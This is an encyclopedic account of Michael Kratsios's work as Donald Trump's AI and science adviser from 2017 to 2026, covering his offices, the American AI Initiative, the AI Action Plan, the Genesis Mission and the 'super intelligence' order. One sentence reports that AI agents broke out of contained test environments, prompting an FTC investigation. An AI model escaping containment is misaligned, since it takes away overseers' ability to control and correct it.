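# Michael Kratsios as Donald Trump's adviser on AI, 2017 to 2026

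## The posts Kratsios has held and the power they carry

Michael Kratsios (born 1986) is an American official who has advised Donald Trump on technology in both of Trump's terms. Since March 2025 he has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. He is also the president's science adviser. In the first term he led the American AI Initiative, the national AI strategy that Trump launched in 2019 through Executive Order 13859. In the second he shared the job of writing the AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. He favours light regulation, and as early as May 2018 he told company representatives that the administration would not regulate AI heavily.

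Much of his work on AI has gone through executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies. Agencies have to follow these orders, but the orders cannot by themselves change a statute or provide new money.

### Career

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in political science and worked as a financial analyst. He then worked for the investor Peter Thiel, first at the hedge fund Clarium Capital, where he became chief financial officer, and later as Thiel's chief of staff. After the 2016 election, Thiel hired him to work on Trump's transition.

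In March 2017 Trump made Kratsios deputy chief technology officer of the United States, a post inside OSTP. The chief technology officer's post was vacant, and almost everyone else in that office had left. OSTP had no director either. As OSTP's only political appointee, Kratsios became its de facto head at 30, although an administration official said in early 2018 that a "triumvirate" of Kratsios and his colleagues Ted Wackler and Rachael Leonard was running it.

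Trump nominated Kratsios as chief technology officer in March 2019, and the Senate confirmed him by unanimous consent on 1 August. By then OSTP had a director, the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier, so Kratsios had a higher title but was no longer the senior figure in the office. In July 2020 he also became acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Of all his posts, this one came closest to ordinary executive authority, because the under secretary oversees research agencies with large budgets. He held both jobs until Trump left office on 20 January 2021.

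Two months later he joined Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares training data for AI developers and sells to the US military. He became its managing director and head of strategy in May 2021. He returned to politics in late 2024 to oversee technology policy for Trump's second transition. Trump announced Kratsios's nomination as OSTP director on 22 December.

Kratsios took up the role of science adviser, which needs no Senate vote, on inauguration day, 20 January 2025. The directorship requires Senate confirmation. The Senate commerce committee advanced his nomination by 24 votes to 4, and the full Senate confirmed him by 74 to 25 on 25 March 2025.

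### What the offices can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president. Its director's influence comes from access to the president, helping to draft executive orders, and the coordinating jobs those orders assign him. He cannot license an AI model, fine a company or write rules that companies must follow. Those powers belong to regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and only Congress can appropriate money.

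He usually shares these jobs. In January 2025 Trump ordered his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to produce the AI Action Plan within 180 days. The order, reprinted in CounselStack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, also required them to work with the president's economic, domestic policy and budget chiefs.

The Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, divides responsibility similarly. The science adviser provides "general leadership", FedScoop reported, and coordinates the agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. The energy secretary takes the lead in carrying out the programme and gathers the resources for its computing platform. Kratsios can therefore bring the agencies together and set priorities, but the energy secretary oversees the laboratories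 and supercomputers.

Kratsios can influence how the government spends research money, but he cannot spend it himself. In August 2017 he and the budget director, Mick Mulvaney, signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to favour technologies with several uses and to cut idealistic projects. Mulvaney's signature mattered because his office assembles the president's budget request. Congress can disregard that request, but it expects the science adviser to defend it. On 22 July 2026 lawmakers questioned Kratsios about cuts to research. He told them that overall federal funding for science would decline in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

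Kratsios also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. It advises the president and makes recommendations, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) page. Trump created the present council in January 2025 but left it without members for fourteen months; the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) dates the first appointments to 25 March 2026. Trump has since commissioned a report from the council on the risks of AI.

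The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main tester of AI models, is outside Kratsios's chain of command. It is a small Commerce Department body that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report does not identify the office, which could be OSTP, and does not establish that Kratsios has gained any say over CAISI's work.

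### The "super intelligence" order

In the autumn of 2026, Trump gave Kratsios a task that shows what an executive order cannot do without Congress. The task arose from Trump's proposal at the UN General Assembly in September to call AI "super intelligence", because he said "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the executive order cites no other consultation.

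Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September. Agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and otherwise applies only as far as the law allows.

The change affects only the label. According to Stanciuc, SI under the order means whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition, in title 15 of the US Code, is broad. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which would plausibly include an email spam filter. AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, so readers of federal documents from after September 2026 have to distinguish the two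 senses.

Agencies were able to change their own vocabulary quickly. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, carries a modification date of 30 September 2026, the day after the signing. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents the Genesis Mission and the administration's education programmes under the new name. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

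Trump cannot amend the US Code by order, so he gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a definition of super intelligence for Congress and to advise on whether it should replace the Code's existing definition of AI. Other provisions, including Trump's own AI order of January 2025, use the existing definition. If Congress replaced it with one that covered only the most capable systems, all of those provisions would apply more narrowly.

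The 60 days ran out on Saturday 28 November 2026. By 5 December no public record showed that Kratsios had delivered the draft, and its contents, if it exists, are unknown. He may have sent it to Congress without publishing it. A draft would have no legal force until both chambers passed a bill and the president signed it. That became less likely when the Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterms, because from January 2027 Kratsios would need Democratic votes for his wording.

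### Who else holds authority over AI

For most of the second term, someone other than Kratsios has been the administration's leading figure on AI. The first was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as special adviser for AI and crypto until March 2026. The press called him the "AI czar", a nickname for a White House official who coordinates one subject without running a department. Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser who had helped shape the AI Action Plan, left at the end of June to found an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*).

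Kratsios outlasted them both, but their authority went to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rather than to him. According to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, she was the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months and directed the departments and agencies that work on AI policy during that time.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director; and Emil Michael, who now runs the Pentagon research office that Kratsios led in 2020. Vice President JD Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries also serve. Sacks returned as an outside adviser, joined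 by former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

Kratsios is not among the people Riley named. That list may be incomplete, so he could hold an ordinary seat, but he is neither the chair nor a vice chair. His absence from the leadership is conspicuous because he is the president's science adviser and the body deals with the most prominent technology on his agenda.

The Force has no statutory authority and no budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), but its leaders bring the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after AI agents broke out of contained test environments. Kratsios has no comparable power to contribute.

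The Force's charter gives it two competing aims: to plan for threats that AI makes possible, and to prevent "overregulation and regulatory capture". It also has to reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". In mid-October it adopted the charter and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, which puts the deadline in February 2027. Trump has asked both Clayton's Force and the science council for reports on AI risk, and Kratsios has a formal role in only one.

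The Force had answered to Trump and Wiles, but a month into its work, on 6 November, Trump announced that his deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller, would replace Wiles three days later. Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that Wiles moved to the president's political operation. The "void" in the headline of The Information's article refers to AI and cyber policy after these departures. Such a gap might favour a science adviser who had served in both terms and knew the agencies, but it might equally favour Clayton, who already had a charter and a deadline.

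### Objections to the appointment

Kratsios is the first nominee for OSTP director who does not have a doctorate, and he has never worked as a research scientist. Some experts criticised the nomination for that reason. The science adviser has to weigh evidence in fields from epidemiology to nuclear physics, and researchers count on the office to argue for them when the White House writes its budget. An adviser with no scientific training depends more on staff to assess the evidence and may have less standing when arguing for researchers.

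The case for Kratsios rests on his experience. Most of the job is coordination between agencies, which he had already done, for a time as the office's de facto head. AI was also the administration's main interest in science policy, and he had run Trump's AI strategy once before. Senators seem to have found this sufficient. Republicans held 53 seats in March 2025, so at least 21 of his 74 votes came from outside the party. But the vote is better evidence of political acceptability than of scientific judgement, because senators commonly defer to a president's choice of adviser.

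Criticism has since moved from his credentials to his views on science. In an October 2026 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Kratsios argued that science is slowing down and that the private sector should play a larger part in it. Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, called the evidence for a slowdown "relatively weak" and saw "fundamental problems" with the rest of his account. Trained researchers disagree on these questions, so a doctorate would not have kept Kratsios out of the dispute.

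His ties to industry raise a separate worry about his incentives, whether or not he has favoured a former employer. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a data analysis company that relies heavily on government contracts, and Scale AI sells to both the Pentagon and the leading AI developers. Kratsios joined Scale within about two months of leaving the Pentagon's research office, then returned to government, where he advises the president on how to treat the industry.

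Kratsios's experience at the AI company Scale is useful to him as an adviser because he saw how developers buy data and build models, which few academic scientists had seen when he joined. His defenders can add that OSTP neither awards the big contracts nor regulates anyone, which is enough to rebut the narrow charge that he steers business to old colleagues. It is a weaker defense against the broader charge that he favors the AI industry, because he can advise against regulating AI as part of his job, and such advice is worth more to the industry than any single contract.

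## The first term: the American AI Initiative and the OECD AI Principles

Kratsios's first big public event on AI was the summit "Artificial Intelligence for American Industry" on 10 May 2018. More than 100 officials, academics, laboratory heads and business leaders attended, according to the *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Bloomberg (2018) counted more than 40 companies, including Google, Facebook, Goldman Sachs and Boeing. Journalists could not attend, as Fox Business' *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* noted, but OSTP published Kratsios's remarks.

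He promised the companies as much freedom as possible to develop AI. He argued that governments had not regulated the lightbulb, the telephone or the aeroplane before their inventors made them work, and that AI was "still in its infancy". He also expected strict rules to drive development to other countries, and said that drones were delivering medicine in Rwanda in a way that American rules prohibited in Raleigh, North Carolina. He ruled out international commitments based on fear of worst-case scenarios.

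The historical comparison fits inventions that nobody has yet sold, but by 2018 AI was already being sold in some fields. A month before the summit, the Food and Drug Administration had approved the first AI device for medical diagnosis, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes. OSTP listed the approval as an example of removing barriers to innovation, although the agency reviews such devices before doctors can use them.

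Kratsios called some job losses inevitable and said the government could not "sit idle" and hope the market would sort them out. His remedies were apprenticeships, retraining and at least $200 million a year in grants for science and computing education.

The summit created one new body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of the government's most senior research officials. Kratsios signed its charter with the heads of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The committee could recommend priorities and coordinate agencies' plans, but its charter gave it no money to distribute.

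This fell short of the national strategy that critics had been asking for. China had published its own in July 2017, and Bloomberg reported that its government had made a tenfold increase in AI output a national priority. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive of Intel, attended the summit and called for an American strategy that included government research funding and access to government data. Dean Garfield, who led a technology trade group, described the White House's interest in AI as better late than never.

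### Executive Order 13859

Trump set out a strategy nine months later, on 11 February 2019, when he signed the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019). It launched the American AI Initiative with six objectives: sustained investment in research, wider access to federal data and computing power, fewer barriers to using AI, secure and trustworthy technical standards, a trained workforce, and protection of the American lead from foreign rivals. The order's main tasks and deadlines were as follows.

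| Area | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Agencies identify their priority AI programmes and estimate what they will spend on each | Every year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations |
| Data | The budget director asks the public which federal data and models need better access or quality | 12 May 2019 |
| Workforce | The Select Committee recommends education and training measures focused on American citizens | 12 May 2019 |
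| Protection | The national security adviser gives the president a plan, which may be classified | 11 June 2019 |
| Computing | The Select Committee reports on cloud computing for federally funded AI research | 10 August 2019 |
| Technical standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issues a plan for federal involvement | 10 August 2019 |
| Regulation | The budget director issues guidance on AI to all agencies | 10 August 2019, with regulators' own plans due 180 days after the guidance |

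Almost all the order's deadlines were for documents, and its spending requirements were much looser. Agencies had to "consider" AI a research priority as far as it suited their missions, and each agency head decided how much funding was appropriate. Six agencies, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and NASA, had to favour AI projects when allocating supercomputer time, but only "to the extent appropriate".

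As critics pointed out, the order brought no new money. It applied "subject to the availability of appropriations", as executive orders normally do. Only Congress could supply the funds, so the stronger criticism is that Trump waited another year before asking it to put spending on AI research on a path to doubling.

Kratsios led the initiative, but the order gave him no personal authority. It assigned tasks to the budget director, the OSTP director, the national security adviser and the Select Committee, which he had helped to create. He presented the initiative at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on 28 February 2019, according to the White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* page. The order does not name its drafters, so it is unclear how much of the wording was his.

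### Research money

In 2025, Kratsios described leadership in research and development as the main thrust of the 2019 strategy, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. That is also the easiest part of the strategy to check against figures, although the figures need to be read with some care.

In September 2019 the administration published the government's first count of AI research spending by agency, excluding defence. AIwire (2019) reported that the total in the 2020 budget request was $973.5 million. In *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum* (2019), Kratsios presented the count as a baseline for later years and as evidence that spending had grown. He said the government had spent $1 billion on AI research in 2016 with defence included, and was now spending almost that much without it.

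This comparison is hard to reconcile with his speech at the 2018 summit, where he put unclassified federal spending on AI research at "billions" of dollars in 2017 alone. He probably used different definitions of AI research in the two speeches. Executive Order 13859 did little to clarify the definition, because it defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including applications, data sets and computing infrastructure. That definition was circular, so an agency could raise its AI total by relabelling work it already funded.

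In February 2020 Trump asked Congress for about $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research in 2021 and pledged to double such funding by 2022. MeriTalk reported that the administration measured the doubling from its own request for 2020, which puts the target at about $1.95 billion. More than $830 million of the 2021 request was for the NSF, according to the White House. The Energy Department's science office would get $125 million and the National Institutes of Health $50 million. The Agriculture Department's $100 million was for a grant programme in advanced farm technology "including AI", so presumably not all of it would go to AI.

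AI Business' *White House to increase non-defense AI spending to $1.5b in 2021* reported a 54% increase, measured from Trump's 2020 request. Congress had provided more than he requested for 2020, an estimated $1.118 billion, and the increase over that amount was about 34%.

The same budget would have cut other research, as Vanian (2020) pointed out in *White House proposes big increase in A.I. and quantum spending*. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* reported a fall of $13.8 billion, or 9%, in total federal research and development. MeriTalk reported a 6% rise to $142.2 billion. Both figures can be right if the fall is measured against estimated spending in 2020 and the rise against Trump's much lower request for that year. In that case, agencies would have had less research money than in 2020.

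By August 2020, OSTP said the administration was "on track" to double AI research, according to AIwire's *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). This was a projection, since Congress had not yet passed the 2021 budget. The 2022 budget year began more than eight months after Trump left office, so the last step toward doubling depended on Joe Biden and a new Congress.

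The most visible product of the money was a set of national AI research institutes, partnerships led by universities. In August 2020 the NSF and the Agriculture Department announced the first seven, which would share $140 million over five years. GovCIO's *Kratsios Brings AI, 5G, Future Tech to OSTP Forefront* credits Kratsios with overseeing $1 billion in research for "industries of the future" that year. Most of the $1 billion was for quantum research centres.

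### Standards, compliance and the 2020 legislation

NIST published its standards plan in August 2019, the month it was due. The plan placed no obligations on AI developers. Private bodies write most technical standards in the United States, and federal agencies take part alongside companies, so the plan recommended better coordination between agencies, research into how to measure trustworthiness, and closer work with industry and foreign partners.

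The guidance on regulation took much longer. The budget office issued a draft in January 2020, five months after the deadline, and the final version in November. Regulators' own plans were due in May 2021, by which time Kratsios was at Scale AI.

Few regulators published those plans. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University found that 88% of the agencies they assessed had not done so. Using public sources, they could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements in two executive orders and a related statute. Some agencies may have complied without publishing anything, so the true rate could be higher. Many of the deadlines fell under Biden, so his administration shares responsibility, but the orders gave OSTP no way to penalise agencies that ignored them.

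The second of those orders, Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, dealt with the government's own use of AI. It set nine principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI should be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable, and required each agency to publish an inventory of its unclassified uses of AI. The Stanford paper found that roughly half of the agencies had not filed an inventory.

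Congress gave the American AI Initiative a firmer legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act, passed as part of the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021. The act set up a committee of outside advisers and, inside OSTP, a National AI Initiative Office, whose founding director was the roboticist Lynne Parker. It also authorised almost $4.8 billion for AI research at the NSF over five years, though Congress still had to appropriate the money each year.

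### The OECD AI Principles

The initiative's international part was to promote a global environment favourable to American AI companies. Its main result was US support for the OECD AI Principles. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had assembled more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted on 22 May 2019, contains five values for everyone who builds or operates AI:

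- AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Its developers and operators should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness, including privacy and labour rights, and should build in safeguards such as the capacity for human decisions.
- People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse.
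- The organisations and people responsible for AI should be accountable for its proper functioning.

The OECD AI Principles then make five recommendations to governments, which are to invest in AI research, support the data and infrastructure it needs, adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. The OECD expects countries that adhere to one to do their best to carry it out, but it cannot penalise those that do not.

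Forty-two countries approved the principles: the OECD's 36 members at the time and six others, which VentureBeat listed as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. American officials had helped draft the text. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019), Alexander, a Commerce Department official, said the OECD suited Washington because its members shared democratic values and the United States could use it to "promote a pro-innovation agenda".

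Kratsios made the political case for the OECD principles in a speech in Paris on the eve of their adoption. According to the full text on LittleSis, a database on powerful people, he said that they covered many of the same subjects as the American AI Initiative. He presented them as the first common AI commitment among like-minded democracies and warned that hasty regulation would give authoritarian governments an advantage. He argued that policy should respond to evidence of actual harm, and that countries could gather this evidence only if they first allowed innovation.

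He also told his audience that the recommendations called for "flexible, light touch policy environments", though the words "light touch" do not appear in the text. Under the recommendations, governments should encourage innovation, as he said, but companies should also manage risks systematically at every stage of an AI system's life and give people grounds to contest its decisions. Kratsios could endorse both without giving up the position he had taken in 2018, because each government could decide whether to turn the principles into rules.

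The principles did influence American law in one respect. The definition of AI in the National AI Initiative Act (15 U.S.C. § 9401) repeats the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly. Trump asked Kratsios to reconsider this definition in 2026. The OECD rewrote its own definition in 2023 to cover systems that generate content, and in 2024 it expanded its principle on safety to say that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously.

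Evidence of wider influence is weaker. The OECD (2024) reported that 46 countries had adhered to the principles by December 2023, and it judged the principles a useful reference for national policy. But the OECD was assessing its own work, and governments might have adopted similar policies anyway.

### The G20 and the Global Partnership on AI

In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The White House counted this as an expansion of the principles' influence. The G20 includes China and Russia, so within about a month two authoritarian governments had accepted much of the text that Kratsios had presented as a statement of democratic values. They risked little by accepting it, because the G20 version, like the OECD's, was not binding.

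Kratsios was slower to accept the Global Partnership on AI, an expert forum that Canada and France had proposed in 2018. At first, the United States was the only G7 country that refused to join. The administration feared that the partnership would focus on regulation and hold back American companies. France's digital minister, Cédric O, warned that the refusal would help China, according to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020).

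By May 2020 Kratsios was making much the same argument himself. In an opinion article for The Wall Street Journal (2020), he wrote that countries emerging from the pandemic faced a stark choice between visions of AI and presented the partnership as a way to protect fundamental rights. He told Fox News that China was "twisting" AI to target critics of its government. The United States joined the partnership when it launched on 28 May.

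The terms of the partnership had also changed. Kratsios told the Associated Press that American negotiators had insisted it would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", according to the agency's report in Daily Excelsior, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*. This restriction answered his objection about regulation, but it also limited what the partnership could do about China. In the same interview he complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape the United Nations' standards on facial recognition and surveillance, but the partnership could not set rival standards.

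Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that global companies might have to follow rules developed by the other G7 countries whether or not the United States joined the partnership. Staying out would therefore not necessarily have protected American companies. According to FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*, the partnership initially focused on the response to the coronavirus, and an American supercomputing consortium was to share data and resources with the other G7 countries.

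## The second term: the AI Action Plan at home and abroad

On the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI, which Kratsios considered a product of fear. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" federal policy and called for the AI Action Plan. The order also required the officials drafting the plan to identify measures taken under Biden's order that hindered that policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them (Federal Register, 2025).

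On 30 July 2025, a week after the plan was published, Kratsios described its origins in a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to the CSIS transcript, Trump's transition team had debated whether to write another AI strategy, and decided it wanted a list of actions for agencies to begin as soon as possible.

OSTP asked the public how to strengthen American dominance and avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Kratsios had wondered whether anyone would notice a request from such an obscure office, but about 10,000 replies came in, from AI companies, banks, civil society groups and Hollywood stars. Because the White House had already chosen the plan's direction, the number of replies shows wide interest in AI policy but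 not public agreement with that direction.

*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the plan's authors as Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. Kratsios's office thus had a large part in the writing, though his own ideas are hard to separate from Sacks's.

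### What the plan contains

The plan recommends more than 90 actions under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The examples below come from the copy of the plan in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Pillar | Action | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and act on the answers | OSTP |
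| Innovation | Publish a new national plan for AI research | OSTP |
| Innovation | Fund research into how AI models work and how to control them | DARPA, with CAISI and the NSF |
| Infrastructure | Exempt routine data centre work from full environmental review | No single lead |
| Infrastructure | Identify the trades that data centres need, such as electricians, and help set skill standards | Labor and Commerce departments |
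| International | Assemble packages of American AI technology for export | Commerce Department |
| International | Explore location checks on advanced chips, to keep them out of countries of concern | Commerce Department, OSTP and National Security Council |
| International | Help companies that make DNA to order share data on suspicious customers | OSTP |

OSTP leads only three of the plan's actions alone, all listed in the table, and is too small to lead many more. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for lawmakers, puts the office's annual budget at about $8 million and its staff at an estimated 33 positions. Kratsios's larger task is to coordinate the agencies that lead the other actions.

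The plan only makes recommendations, so Trump signed three executive orders on the day it came out to put parts of it into effect. The government's page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists one order that promotes AI exports, one that speeds up permits for data centres, and one that aims to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government.

### Progress by January 2026

Six months later Kratsios (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, told a House subcommittee that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". His written statement of 14 January supports this only in part. OSTP had issued its request about regulations in late September 2025, but Kratsios named no rule that an agency had changed as a result. He also did not mention the national research plan or the DNA project, though OSTP may have been working on both.

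Kratsios called the effort to cut red tape for AI construction "enormously successful". At CSIS he had said he would judge it by the time between a developer's first permit application and the start of building. He gave Congress no figure for that, so his claim is difficult to check. Private companies were building on a huge scale, but they had begun before the plan.

For 2027 the administration requested $73 million for AI work at NIST, the standards agency, up from $56 million. Nearly all of the increase was for CAISI's part in the plan. The plan's largest result so far is the Genesis Mission, which builds on its calls for automated laboratories and better scientific data.

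### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. According to the Department of Energy (2025), it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* lists the order's six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.

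The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which gives researchers access to the Energy Department's supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI tools. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) quotes Darío Gil, the mission's director, describing the goal as "one closed-loop system". In materials research, for example, an AI model would predict which material has a desired property, a laboratory would make and measure it, and the measurements would improve the model's next prediction. Robots could do much of the laboratory work.

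Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, runs the mission day to day. Kratsios coordinates the agencies and issues guidance to keep their work in line with national objectives, according to the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Energy Department said that it led the mission, but the White House later said that the White House did.

Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the first awards, in December 2025, came to $320 million and went largely to the department's own national laboratories. In February the department published 26 scientific challenges. In June it agreed to a $1 billion research partnership with Japan, which will start with AI-run laboratories, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors.

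Kratsios's contribution is clearest in the Genesis Mission's expansion on 22 July 2026, when he brought in the rest of the government. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) promised research awards, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies, and the Energy Department chose 278 projects that day. The Department of Veterans Affairs is to use health records, genetic data and the Energy Department's computers to detect disease earlier. NASA will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Another project aims to shorten the design and testing of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

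In January Kratsios had called Genesis the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo programme. The $5 billion for Genesis is about 2% of Apollo's cost, based on a comparison he made in February. He said then that the four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, three times the cost of reaching the Moon, which puts Apollo at about $230 billion.

The $5 billion was not a new appropriation either. Kovac reported that Kratsios said it would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and the White House did not say over how many years they would spend it. Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by November, up from about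 40 in July.

Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027. A Senate draft in November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

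The evidence after a year is mostly about money, partners and projects, with little on whether scientists are becoming more productive. The mission would need an agreed measure of scientific productivity before anyone could tell whether productivity had doubled.

### The dispute over research cuts

On the morning of the July announcement, Kratsios went before the House science committee to defend a budget that would cut funding for much of the science around Genesis. The administration had asked for $4.0 billion for the NSF in 2027, $4.8 billion (about 55%) less than Congress provided for 2026. That proposed cut is nearly as large as the whole Genesis commitment.

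NIST would lose 53.8% of its budget. About two-thirds of that cut comes from removing one-time projects that Congress had added in 2026, so the cut to its regular work is smaller. The administration also wanted to end a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers, along with 89 staff positions. It would cut NIST's quantum work from $90 million to $62 million, although Kratsios named quantum technology at the hearing as one of the fields in which the country had to lead.

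Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the damage had already begun. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, Lofgren (2026) cited an Association of American Universities survey in which major research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants to doctoral programmes for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Admissions of American students fell by 13%. Her colleague George Whitesides, using figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal grants, said that the NSF had made 55% fewer grants in 2026 than in 2024 and that their total value had fallen by 30%. The gap might narrow as agencies spend their remaining money late in the budget year, but researchers cannot easily keep staff while they wait.

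Kratsios replied that the system needed reform as well as money. In his written statement, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), he proposed putting individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions", with faster and longer grants and a way for reviewers to champion unconventional ideas. He told the committee that fewer applicants were seeking money for groundbreaking work. Babin, the Republican chairman, defended the budget on similar grounds in *Opening Statement of Chairman Babin*, arguing that government spending is the wrong measure of a golden age.

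These reforms might well help scientists with unusual ideas, and some would cost little, but they are not a reason to cut the NSF's present budget by more than half. Kratsios conceded some of the criticism about delays, saying he wanted grants to return closer to the level of earlier years and would do what he could to help.

The more serious accusation was that the White House was taking NSF money for its own projects. Lofgren asked about nearly $1 billion that she said the agency's research divisions were losing, and about a reported $1.5 billion project backed by OSTP. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to the NSF. According to FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026), he also denied that the White House chose which proposals received funding. Lofgren displayed an NSF workflow chart, supplied by a source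 at the agency, that referred to coordination with the White House "outside of workflow".

Two days later *Nature* reported on an OSTP-led programme called Grand Research Challenges. In a letter of 6 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) said $300 million for it was coming from the NSF's mathematics and physical sciences work. They found it incomprehensible that Kratsios had not known of this at the hearing, where he had spoken of the need to "tackle grand challenges".

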